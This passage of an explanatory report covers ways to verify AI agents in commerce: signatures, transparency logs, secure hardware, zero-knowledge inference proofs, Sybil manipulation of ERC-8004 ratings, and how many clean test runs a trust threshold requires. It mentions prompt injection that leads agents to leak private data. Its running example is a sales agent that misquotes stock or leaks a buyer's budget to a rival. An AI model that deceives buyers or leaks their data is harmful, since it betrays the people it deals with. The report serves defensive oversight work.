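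Some scores are verifiable only in the sense that anyone with the same inputs and settings can reproduce them. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, for example, combines signals such as whether a service is available and where a model ranks on public leaderboards. Being able to repeat the calculation protects against a scorer who invents numbers, but the hardware supplier's agent could be online all year and run on a highly ranked model while misquoting its stock every day.

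### When documents and code are enough

A scorer can use documents to establish what an agent is able to do. Help Net Security reports that 98 of the 100 agents in the June study had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take outbound actions. An attacker could use prompt injection to make such an agent send the data out. A scorer can identify this combination from a list of the agent's features before anyone exploits it.

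*SkillProbe* (2026) describes a tool that checks add-on skills for agents by comparing what their documentation declares with what their code can do. If a skill's documentation mentions only reading a calendar but its code can also delete entries, the tool reports an undeclared function. AgentTrust would catch this only if one of its probes made the agent delete an entry.

Checks of this kind are also useful before an agent receives any work. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes a method for screening agent cards, including those with valid signatures, for deceptive or malicious content, so that a purchasing agent can reject those cards before making contact. The paper notes that an agent with a harmless card may still misbehave once it starts work, and proposes adding monitoring at that stage. A code review of the hardware supplier's sales agent might show that it can send a buyer's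 budget to outside addresses, but a scorer would have to test the running agent to estimate how often it does so.

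## What makes a record of behaviour verifiable?

Suppose the hardware supplier gives the purchasing company a log of 200 orders handled by its sales agent. In four of them, the agent quoted stock that the supplier didn't have, an error rate of 2 per cent. The supplier wrote the log on its own computers, which gives the buyer several reasons for concern.

The supplier may have altered entries, turning a false quote into a correct one, or left some out. If the agent handled 250 orders and the 50 missing ones included 20 false quotes, the true error rate is 9.6 per cent. A different, more careful model may have written the replies in the log. The supplier may have chosen easy tasks, such as orders for parts it always has in stock. It may also have graded the quotes wrongly, for instance by marking every quote as correct unless the customer complained.

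A record is verifiable if someone who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can check it. Several cryptographic techniques make this possible, but each deals with only some of the faults a record can have.

### Signatures and transparency logs

To sign an entry, the supplier's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. It then uses the supplier's private key to turn the hash into a signature. The buyer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If an intruder has edited the entry, the check fails. But the supplier holds the private key, so it can edit the entry and sign it again. The buyer would notice only if it had kept an earlier signed copy.

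A signature from another party gives better protection. AGTP-TRUST requires an issuer to sign the agent's trust score, the time it computed the score, and any breakdown of the score. The supplier can't raise the score or redate an old one, but it could present an unaltered document from before the score fell. Hood therefore asks buyers to check the score's age and recommends a limit of 24 hours for a read-only query and 30 seconds for a purchase.

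Hood also advises issuers to refresh scores at least every five minutes for agents that make transactions. A score refreshed exactly that often would be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time. An attacker who takes over the issuer can also sign any score for any agent, which Hood says the protocol can't prevent. He suggests that buyers compare several issuers and that issuers enter their scores in a transparency log.

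A transparency log is a public list that anyone can check for deleted or altered entries. Its operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that an entry, such as a buyer's order, is in the log, the operator provides the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. For a log of a million entries, this inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. The operator could show different roots to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

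If the supplier logs every quote as soon as the agent sends it, the supplier can't later remove the false ones unnoticed. But the log doesn't reveal quotes that the supplier never entered. Some agents qualify for AGTP-TRUST's Tier 1 through such a log, but that wouldn't help here because it records an agent's origin, not its orders.

Blockchains offer similar protection. According to Ethereum's ERC-8004, nobody can delete the hashes that the registries record. But the files behind them may sit on an ordinary server. If the supplier takes a file down, anyone with a copy can still check it against the hash, but nobody can recover the contents from the hash alone.

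### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment can show which program wrote the log. The processor loads the program into a protected area and hashes it. The program creates a key pair, and the processor signs the hash and the program's public key using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer checks this signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has examined. It can then accept log entries signed by the program, because the supplier can't forge them without the private key, which never leaves the protected area.

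This assumes that the chip resists attack and that the hash covers everything that affects the agent's behaviour. If the protected program reads its instructions from an ordinary file, the supplier can change them without changing the hash. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of infrastructure for agents that trade with one another, that secure hardware can already tie a model's test results to its later responses. They say that to support a claim about an agent's abilities, the whole configuration and the result's period of validity must also match the service on offer.

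Secure hardware can't verify that an order is real, so the supplier could send the protected agent 200 easy orders from made-up customers and get a genuine record of each one.

### Re-execution with money at stake

Another party can check a record by repeating the agent's work and comparing the results. Some systems save effort by doing this only when there is a dispute. AgentChain's developers describe one such system in a post on Ethereum's discussion forum. A client deposits the payment, and a worker locks up collateral, does the job, and publishes the result with a hash that commits the worker to the steps of the computation.

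Anyone watching can then challenge the result. The two sides divide the computation into eight parts, find where they first disagree, and divide that part again. Eleven rounds are enough to narrow four billion steps down to one, which is small enough to check directly. The loser forfeits its collateral to the winner.

This works only if an honest computation gives the same result every time, and language models often don't. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that rounding can vary with the software and with how many requests the computer processes together, and that one different word changes everything after it. An honest worker could therefore lose its collateral because the challenger's computer rounded differently. TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, tolerates such differences by comparing fingerprints of the model's internal values. But its results are statistical, and the checker needs a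 copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it to check closed models.

Another post on Ethereum's forum suggests checking only a random sample of outputs to cut costs. If validators re-run one job in twenty, the worker's collateral has to exceed twenty times the gain from faking a job. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a stake proportional to the volume a supplier handles, so the supplier has more to lose as its business grows.

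Buyers also need to know who checked the record. An early version of Ethereum's standard allowed the validator to be a staked service, a committee or a single trusted agent. A record marked "validated" may therefore depend on one party's judgement.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply, without relying on special hardware or validators. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). When the agent replies, the supplier's software expresses the model's calculation as a set of equations and computes a proof that the committed weights, the prompt and the reply satisfy them. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

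Proofs for large models have recently become much more practical. The figures below come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they are only roughly comparable. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| System | Model | Work proved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds on 32 processor threads |
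| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion weights) | Windows of 1,024 tokens | About 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the DeepProve figure from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). Solberg developed Sable and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

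Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If the sales agent makes 30 model calls of that length to complete a server order, the proofs cost about $1.92 and take 46 minutes on one processor. The cost is small for a $20,000 order, but the buyer would have to receive the proofs after the negotiation.

Not every such proof hides the model's weights. Sable's proofs reveal some of the model's internal values, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends Sable for open models and for auditors.

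FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. The option that checks every token of a stored reply uses a looser standard and, according to Solberg, also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. If the agent wrote "Forty servers are in stock, but twelve are reserved", the supplier could drop everything after "stock" and still prove the remaining text. Sable's proof also covers where the reply ended.

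Proofs can also require changes to the model. Sable replaces the usual arithmetic with exact integer calculations. In its version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7 per cent of positions in a test text. On two benchmarks, its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A scorer should still test the version that the supplier will run, since a small difference early in a negotiation could change the outcome.

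Spot checks are much faster. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals one path through the network for the buyer to check. But a spot check can miss a change elsewhere in the network, and this method also reveals some of the weights to the buyer.

The table shows which faults in the supplier's log each technique can remove.

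| Technique | Altered entries | Missing entries | Different model | Chosen tasks | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature | Only changes by outsiders | No | No | No | No |
| Transparency log | Yes, after entry | Only deletions after entry | No | No | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the program signs each entry | No | Yes, if the chip is secure | No | If the grading program also runs there |
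| Staked re-execution | For the jobs that someone checks | No | If results are repeatable | No | If a program can do the grading |
| Zero-knowledge proof | For the prompt and reply it covers | No | Yes | No | If the proof covers the grading program |

### Can a proof show that the agent behaved well?

For some tasks, such as sorting a list, a program can decide whether an agent's result is correct, and Sun and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof can establish this. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether an agent misled a buyer about delivery. The supplier could prove that a particular LLM judge gave its log 98 per cent, but the proof would not correct any mistakes the judge made.

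An authentic approval can also be poor evidence of good work. Sun and colleagues describe an escrow, an account that holds a payment until someone approves the work. The escrow may function correctly and still pay for bad work, because the authorised evaluator approved it on little evidence. Of the 12 systems and standards for agent commerce they examined, none fully ensured that accepted work met the agreed requirements. Seven did so partly or under extra assumptions, and five did not.

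A supplier can prove that a log is complete only within limits. If a program in secure hardware numbers its entries, a buyer who receives entries 56 and 58 will know that 57 is missing. An unbroken sequence could therefore prove the log complete for that copy of the program, but the supplier might run a second copy on another machine for the customers it intends to deceive.

### How to expose missing entries

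For tests, a scorer can register each run before it starts by publishing the agent's version, the number of probes, the passing score, and a hash that fixes the probes without revealing them. The scorer later publishes the result, and a registered run with no published result counts as a failure. Without registration, an operator could keep trying until the agent passed, then show buyers only the pass. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

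ERC-8004's Validation Registry would provide part of this protection. Each request goes on the blockchain before the validator responds, so buyers can see failed checks and unanswered requests. But the supplier still chooses which jobs to submit, and it can look at the agent's output before deciding. The related proposal ERC-8126 leaves the operator even more discretion, because only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results and posting an attestation to the registry is optional.

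For real orders, buyers can keep their own logs. Both agents could sign a receipt when a negotiation opens, before either side knows the outcome, and the buyer could enter the receipt's hash in a public log. This would prevent the supplier from denying the negotiation and the buyer from inventing one. Even if only half of the customers kept receipts, they would reveal about 25 of the 50 missing orders. A buyer could refuse to deal with any supplier that wouldn't sign. The supplier could still pad its log with easy orders from customers it controls, so the buyer would also need to know who the other customers were.

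### How widely are these techniques used?

Many companies can't yet reliably show which of their agents took an action, because the agents share keys and anyone who has a shared key can pass as any agent that uses it. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the software company Gravitee, in which 46 per cent said they still authenticate agents this way.

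The Agent Name Service, a standard that identifies agents through the internet's domain name system, joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026 with the support of 11 organisations. Its specification covers versioning, public log auditing and integrity monitoring, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The standard would help a buyer establish who runs a sales agent and which version is in use, but it would not show how many customers the agent has misled.

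The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also starting with identity. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the institute is working on baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people, and establishing who delegated authority to them.

ERC-8004's Validation Registry was still in testing in spring 2026. On 26 April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, while a working group finalised the process for attestations from secure hardware. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmed deployment on a main network by 13 May, although more than 170,000 agents had registered on the three networks it studied. When the standard's official code repository added the 0G blockchain on 11 June, 0G's main network had only the identity and reputation contracts, according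 to 0G Labs (2026).

Some researchers want to extend proofs to claims about the physical world. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In its main example, a supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that the supplier's products meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are stable, but the supporting records are confidential. CCTI plans to develop attestations that tie data to its source, and proofs that combine them without revealing the data. It hypothesises that agents could then reach agreements that would otherwise fail for lack of trust. For the server order, a warehouse's attested stock count could show whether forty servers were available, which a proof about the sales agent's model can't do.

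## Can ratings from an agent's customers replace tests?

Every buyer tries out the hardware supplier's agent on a real order, so 200 customer ratings could give a purchasing company free evidence of the agent's behaviour that few scorers could afford to collect. But the ratings are only useful if they come from real customers, they all measure the same thing, and faking them costs more than it brings in.

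The ratings in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry are public, so researchers can check them. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Theirs is the first study of the protocol to compare several blockchains. They describe it as the first empirical study of the protocol, but Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) had already covered Ethereum.

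### Are there agents to rate?

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Average number of ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents have no link to a registration file, so a buyer can't learn from the registry what they do or how to reach them. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain have a valid file, but few of the files list a service. One stock description of an AI trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

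Even the figures of 3, 4 and 15 per cent may be too high. The study's abstract says these agents have a "live" service endpoint, but the researchers counted the services listed in the files.

People have rated many of the placeholders anyway. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents (41 per cent) had no link to a registration file at the end of the study. Some may have had one earlier, but it is hard to see how customers would have found those that never did.

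Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that buyers can rely on when someone may be trying to manipulate it. The ratings behind it must measure the same thing on the same scale. No one must be able to move the score at will with a few false ratings. Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify, and manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator can gain.

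### Do the ratings share a scale?

Suppose three customers are delighted with the hardware supplier's agent but rate it on different scales. One enters 95 out of 100, another enters 5 for five stars, and the third enters 1 to confirm that the agent answered its messages, so the average rating is about 34.

ERC-8004's contract lets reviewers enter almost any number, and its averaging function would combine those numbers even if they measure different things. On Base, 764 ratings exceed 100. Of these, 730 are tagged "revenues" and are probably amounts of money. A buyer can limit the average to one tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. Among 19 ratings on Ethereum tagged "review", the median is 4 but a quarter are 86 or higher, so some reviewers apparently rate out of 5 and others out of 100.

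The standard leaves tags open so that one registry can hold response times and trading profits as well as opinions, but each buyer then has to work out which numbers are comparable.

If scores measured an agent's quality, agents that scored well on one blockchain should tend to score well on another. Researchers found almost no correlation (0.05) among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. This evidence is weaker than it seems because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare, and because nobody verifies an operator's claim that two registrations belong to the same agent.

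### How many false ratings does it take?

Suppose the supplier's agent has n honest ratings with an average of m, and a tier requires an average of at least t. The supplier adds k false ratings, each at the maximum value v. The new average is (nm + kv) / (n + k), which reaches the threshold when

nm + kv ≥ t(n + k).

Collecting the terms in k gives k(v − t) ≥ n(t − m), so the supplier needs

k = n(t − m) / (v − t)

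false ratings, rounded up to a whole number. If the agent has ten ratings averaging 80, the threshold is 90 and the maximum is 100, k is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10. The honest ratings total 800, the false ones add 1,000, and 1,800 divided by 20 is 90.

To reach a threshold of 90, a supplier with 1,000 honest ratings averaging 80 would need 1,000 false top ratings, but few agents have nearly that many ratings. One top rating is enough for the median agent on each of the three blockchains, and five are enough for 68 to 88 per cent of agents.

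These figures assume that buyers ignore values above 100. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so the supplier could raise its average from 80 to 90 with a single rating of 190. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but sabotage is still easy. Suppose a supplier has ten ratings averaging 95 and a rival adds a 0. The average falls to 86.4, and the supplier needs four new perfect ratings to get back to 90. When the threshold is near the top of the scale, it takes more than one good rating to offset a bad one.

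The researchers recommend replacing the mean with the median, or with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. The median is the middle rating, so a rating of 190 moves it no further than a rating of 100 would. Manipulators can move it wherever they like only if they outnumber the honest reviewers. But when ratings have a maximum, the median isn't always harder than the mean to push past a threshold. The table shows how many perfect ratings the supplier would have to add to ten honest ones.

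| Honest ratings | To raise the mean to 90 | To raise the median to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 88 | 2 | 10 |
| Ten of 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten of 60 | 30 | 11 |
| Six of 70 and four of 95 | 10 | 3 |

The median protects most against false ratings when an agent is just short of the threshold, where a few of them would be enough to lift the mean over it, and least when honest customers disagree. It can also hide misconduct. If an agent satisfies six customers, who rate it 100, and cheats four, who rate it 0, its median is 100 and its mean is 60. The share of very low ratings is a better measure of how often the agent cheats than either average.

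### Did the reviewers deal with the agent?

ERC-8004's contract stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. Anyone else can rate it without having dealt with it, so an owner can simply rate the agent from another account. Reviewers may attach a proof of payment or a link to a task, but 98.7 per cent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and 100 per cent on BNB Smart Chain include neither.

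Real customers might have left this evidence out, so the researchers looked for payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of a web request. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had made any x402 payment during the study, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The researchers counted payments to anyone, so the share of reviewers who had paid the agent they rated may be lower.

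However, this check misses customers who used a free service or paid in another way. A developer on Ethereum's discussion forum describes companies that pay through a regulated custodian, which signs the payments with its own key. If such a company rated a supplier from its own account, it would look as if it had never bought anything.

Submitting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. One rating is enough to move the median agent past a threshold of 90, so these are also the median costs of an attack.

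On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of an attack. Past income is only a rough guide to what a manipulator could gain, and the attack cost excludes setting up new accounts. Neither limitation matters much in the hardware supplier's case, because its ten false ratings would cost about 3 cents on Base or 55 cents on Ethereum, and a $20,000 order may depend on them.

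### How shared funding reveals connected reviewers

Sybil identities are accounts that one party controls but passes off as independent. Opening one is free, but a new account normally can't submit a rating until someone sends it currency for the fee. The researchers traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to the one that first funded that account, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including sources on different blockchains.

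| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other valid ratings | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

The last row comes from the study's abstract. Its detailed breakdown gives slightly different figures of 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 per cent.

This method can flag honest reviewers. An exchange may pay out to many customers from one account, so two strangers who withdrew from the same exchange could have the same first funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that opens and funds accounts for its users would create the same pattern. The method can also miss a manipulator who funds each account from a different source.

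These cases can be hard to tell apart, even with payment records. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings with a declared proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that a declared proof means little, because anyone can put anything in that field. But 669 ratings on Base include a code that leads to a real payment, and 668 of those payments went into a single escrow belonging to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents. Reviewers may have copied the codes from other people's payments, or connected accounts may have paid for jobs to rate them. Or the reviewers may be ordinary customers of that system whose funds come from a common source.

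In some groups, the reviewers' behaviour makes the case for manipulation much stronger. On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89 per cent of the ratings were 100. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The funding rule excludes smart contracts, so the researchers had to trace this operator separately.

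The flagged shares are therefore uncertain, but even if half the flagged reviewers on Base were independent, the other half would still make up 45 per cent of all reviewers there.

Connected reviewers can raise or lower an agent's score. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged reviewers raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Twenty accounts that shared a funder wrote about three quarters of all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain, and most of their ratings were 70. It is unclear who would benefit from thousands of these scores. The researchers think such patterns are more consistent with automated rating than with independent reviews.

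### Which remedies would help?

ERC-8004's designers warn that an average of every rating is open to Sybil attacks. According to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, a buyer who requests a summary must list the reviewers to include. But a buyer can meet this requirement by listing every reviewer. A careful buyer would list only those it trusts, but without the flagged accounts, roughly 480 reviewers remain for more than 34,000 rated agents.

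Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised their paper in response to the team's feedback, which the paper doesn't include. They also recommend several changes to the standard.

**Bounded scales.** The researchers would give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, since a high number is good for quality but bad for response time. The contract would reject values outside the range, and one standard tag would hold overall ratings. This would solve the scale problem and stop a single extreme value from dominating an average. Nuwa's modified version of the contracts already restores the 0 to 100 limits from Ethereum's previous text. But a supplier could still submit ten false ratings of 100.

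**Robust averages and caps.** One account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting each reviewer once would prevent this, but the owner could then use 1,181 accounts instead. Caps and medians therefore help only to the extent that creating reviewer accounts is expensive. For this reason, the researchers also suggest limiting the combined influence of accounts with a common funder, although this would penalise honest customers who fund their accounts through the same exchange.

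**Payment-backed ratings.** If only paying customers can leave ratings, a supplier can still rate itself by opening a second account and ordering its own servers. It gets the money back, minus fees. Suppose a marketplace charges 2 per cent and weights each rating by the amount paid. To match $100,000 of honest orders, the supplier would have to place $100,000 of fake orders and pay $2,000 in fees. The fees make fake ratings more expensive, but they could still be worth paying to win one fraudulent $20,000 order. If customers pay the supplier directly, without a marketplace, there is almost no fee.

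Payments are also hard to verify. The study suggests checking that the reviewer paid the agent's registered account before submitting the rating. But all 668 payments to the Agent Commerce Protocol would fail this check, because the money went into a shared escrow. For the check to work, the escrow would have to certify which agent each customer had hired.

Ethereum's original draft required an agent to authorise its reviewers when it accepted their tasks. This would have stopped a rival from giving it a score of 0 without placing an order, but it wouldn't have prevented false praise, since the supplier could authorise its own accounts. The supplier might also have refused tasks from customers it expected to complain. A commenter on Ethereum's forum recommended dropping the requirement because it discouraged feedback without preventing Sybil attacks. The contract in use doesn't have it, so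 buyers and saboteurs can both leave bad ratings without the supplier's permission.

A buyer could give more weight to reviewers with a good record, but a group of false accounts can build one by praising one another. The buyer could instead start with customers it already knows and extend some trust to the reviewers they vouch for. False accounts would then gain influence only if someone in that network endorsed them. This puts new suppliers at a disadvantage, because their honest customers may have no connection to the buyer. In a reply to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, developers of a tool for exploring the feedback network report that ordinary key-controlled accounts dominate it. Such an account doesn't show whether a customer, another agent or the supplier's own software controls it.

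Some buyers may prefer to leave the filtering to a specialist. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. That score protects only the buyers who use Helixa, and they have to rely on its judgement.

A reviewer could stake a deposit and lose it if a dispute shows that the rating was false. Suppose ten false ratings would bring the supplier $20,000, and disputes expose one false rating in four. The supplier would expect to lose 2.5 deposits, so each deposit would have to exceed $8,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. Few honest customers would tie up that much money to help strangers choose a supplier.

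Asking the agent's side for the deposit is more practical. Another proposal on Ethereum's forum would have agents deposit more as they take on more valuable tasks, and lose part of the deposit if independent arbitrators confirm a complaint. A participant in the same discussion objects that a deposit provides too little security for most uses unless someone can verify what happened and settle disputes. The scheme would therefore still need evidence about the agent's behaviour, at least for disputed orders.

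AgentBond, a system of this type on a test network, calculates an agent's reputation from completed payments, disputes and forfeited bonds. Its developers claim that nobody can fake this record because every entry is a blockchain transaction. But a supplier could hire its own agent thirty times, approve the work each time and never open a dispute.

Ratings should not carry over from one blockchain to another until these problems are under control. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes a project to link an agent's separate registrations, which would spare an honest supplier from building a new reputation on every blockchain. But the median rating costs about a twentieth as much on Base as on Ethereum, so if ratings were portable, a manipulator could buy them where they are cheapest and use them everywhere.

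### What can honest customers see?

If every rating came from a real, independent customer, buyers could learn from the ratings whether the supplier delivers forty working servers on time and at the price its agent quoted. A scorer can't establish this by talking to the agent, so without customer reports it would have to buy servers.

Customer ratings can still mislead if some customers are more likely to leave one than others. Say 900 of the supplier's customers are satisfied and 100 are not. If a tenth of the satisfied customers and half of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the supplier will get 90 good ratings and 50 bad ones. Judging by the ratings, about 36 per cent of customers are dissatisfied, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If dissatisfied customers are instead less likely to leave a rating, the ratings will be too favourable. A buyer who knows the total number of orders,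 for instance from signed receipts, can at least work out how many customers left no rating.

Customers cannot see some misconduct. If the supplier's agent leaks a buyer's budget to a rival bidder in 100 of 1,000 negotiations, and buyers discover 5 per cent of the leaks, only five customers will have a reason to complain. The record will suggest a leak rate of 0.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent, and ratings from another 9,000 customers would not correct this error. A scorer could test for leaks by approaching the agent as a buyer with an invented budget, then asking about that budget while posing as the rival.

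## How much evidence does a high threshold require?

Suppose a scorer negotiates with the hardware supplier's agent 50 times, mentions an invented budget each time and never finds that the agent has passed it to a rival bidder. An agent that leaks one budget in 20 would still get through 50 negotiations without a leak about 8 per cent of the time, so the scorer can't confidently rule out a leak rate that high.

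### The zero-failure rule

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each trial, and one result doesn't affect the next, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. Suppose a tier requires a success rate above 99 per cent. An agent at exactly 99 per cent would complete n trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, and a worse agent would do so less often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent meets the standard, the scorer needs enough clean trials to make 0.99ⁿ no more than 5 per cent. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the agent must complete 299 trials without a failure.

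A scorer can also get a rough upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1 per cent. The table also shows how many trials a scorer needs if it decides in advance to tolerate one or two failures.

| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure | Trials with at most two failures |
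|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that engineers have long used tests of this kind on mechanical and electrical parts. Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight sets of test prompts for AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Seven of the sets are large enough to show that a harmful response occurs less than 1 per cent of the time. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so none can show a rate below 0.1 per cent.

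The scorer has to decide how many failures it will tolerate before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 473. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99 per cent can then pass with no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

A scorer can stop early to refuse an agent without risking a wrong promotion. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends adding trials only while the agent still has a realistic chance of certification. Stopping early to promote an agent requires an "anytime-valid" bound, which holds whenever the scorer stops. Such bounds are somewhat wider than those for a fixed number of trials, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) finds that, as the standard rises, the number of trials needed grows at the same rate for both.

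Testing alone is impractical for showing that failures are very rare. The same paper calculates that it would take about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion. It proposes proving mathematically that a program can't fail on most inputs and testing only a sample of the rest. Technical limits on an agent could reduce the testing needed in the same way. If the supplier's agent can't see the buyer's budget in 90 per cent of negotiations, the scorer needs to test only the other 10 per cent. It then takes 299 clean trials instead of 2,995 to show that fewer than one negotiation in 1,000 ends in a leak.

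Agents can also fail in ways nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an anytime-valid upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. A standard rough estimate of that chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If six types of failure occur once each in 300 negotiations, the chance that the next one will produce a new type is about 2 per cent.

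### What eight clean weeks can show

The Cloud Security Alliance requires eight weeks without a critical incident before an agent can become a Principal. If incidents happen at a constant average rate of λ a week, the chance of none in eight weeks is e^(−8λ). An agent that averages 0.37 incidents a week, or about 19 a year, has a 5 per cent chance of going eight weeks without one, so meeting the requirement doesn't rule out a rate that high. Showing at the same 5 per cent level that an agent averages fewer than one incident a year would take about three years without an incident.

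The number of orders matters too. A purchasing agent that handles 3 orders a week completes 24 in eight weeks, and a clean record over those orders is still consistent with critical incidents in up to 12 per cent of orders. At 300 orders a week, the limit over the same period is about 0.12 per cent.

The number of orders also matters for the accuracy gates. An agent that gets 199 of 200 orders right has an observed accuracy of 99.5 per cent, which clears the 99 per cent gate. But this result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its true accuracy is above about 97.6 per cent.

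### How many of the agents that pass deserve to?

The chance that an agent that passes a test meets the standard depends partly on the share of applicants that meet it, so passing a test with 95 per cent confidence doesn't mean that an agent has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the standard.

Suppose a tier requires a 99 per cent success rate and there are two kinds of applicant. The weaker agents succeed 98 per cent of the time and the better ones 99.5 per cent. A buyer placing 1,000 orders would see about 20 failures from a weaker agent and 5 from a better one. The scorer promotes any agent that succeeds on all 100 test tasks.

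A better agent passes with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 per cent, and a weaker one with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. If one in ten of 1,000 applicants is a better agent, about 61 better agents and 119 weaker ones will pass. Only about a third of the agents in the tier will belong there, even though weaker agents usually fail the test.

A longer test can solve this problem but create another one.

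| Rule | Weaker agents that pass | Better agents that pass | Share of the tier that is of the better kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 successes in 100 tasks | 13% | 61% | 34% |
| 299 in 299 | 0.2% | 22% | 91% |
| At least 996 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 44% | Over 99% |
| At least 2,980 in 3,000 | Under 0.01% | 92% | Over 99% |

The 299-task rule keeps out almost all the weaker agents, but it also rejects 78 of every 100 better ones, because an agent that fails on average once in 200 tasks will probably fail at least once in 299. To admit most of the better agents, the scorer has to allow some failures, and then needs thousands of tasks to tell the two kinds apart.

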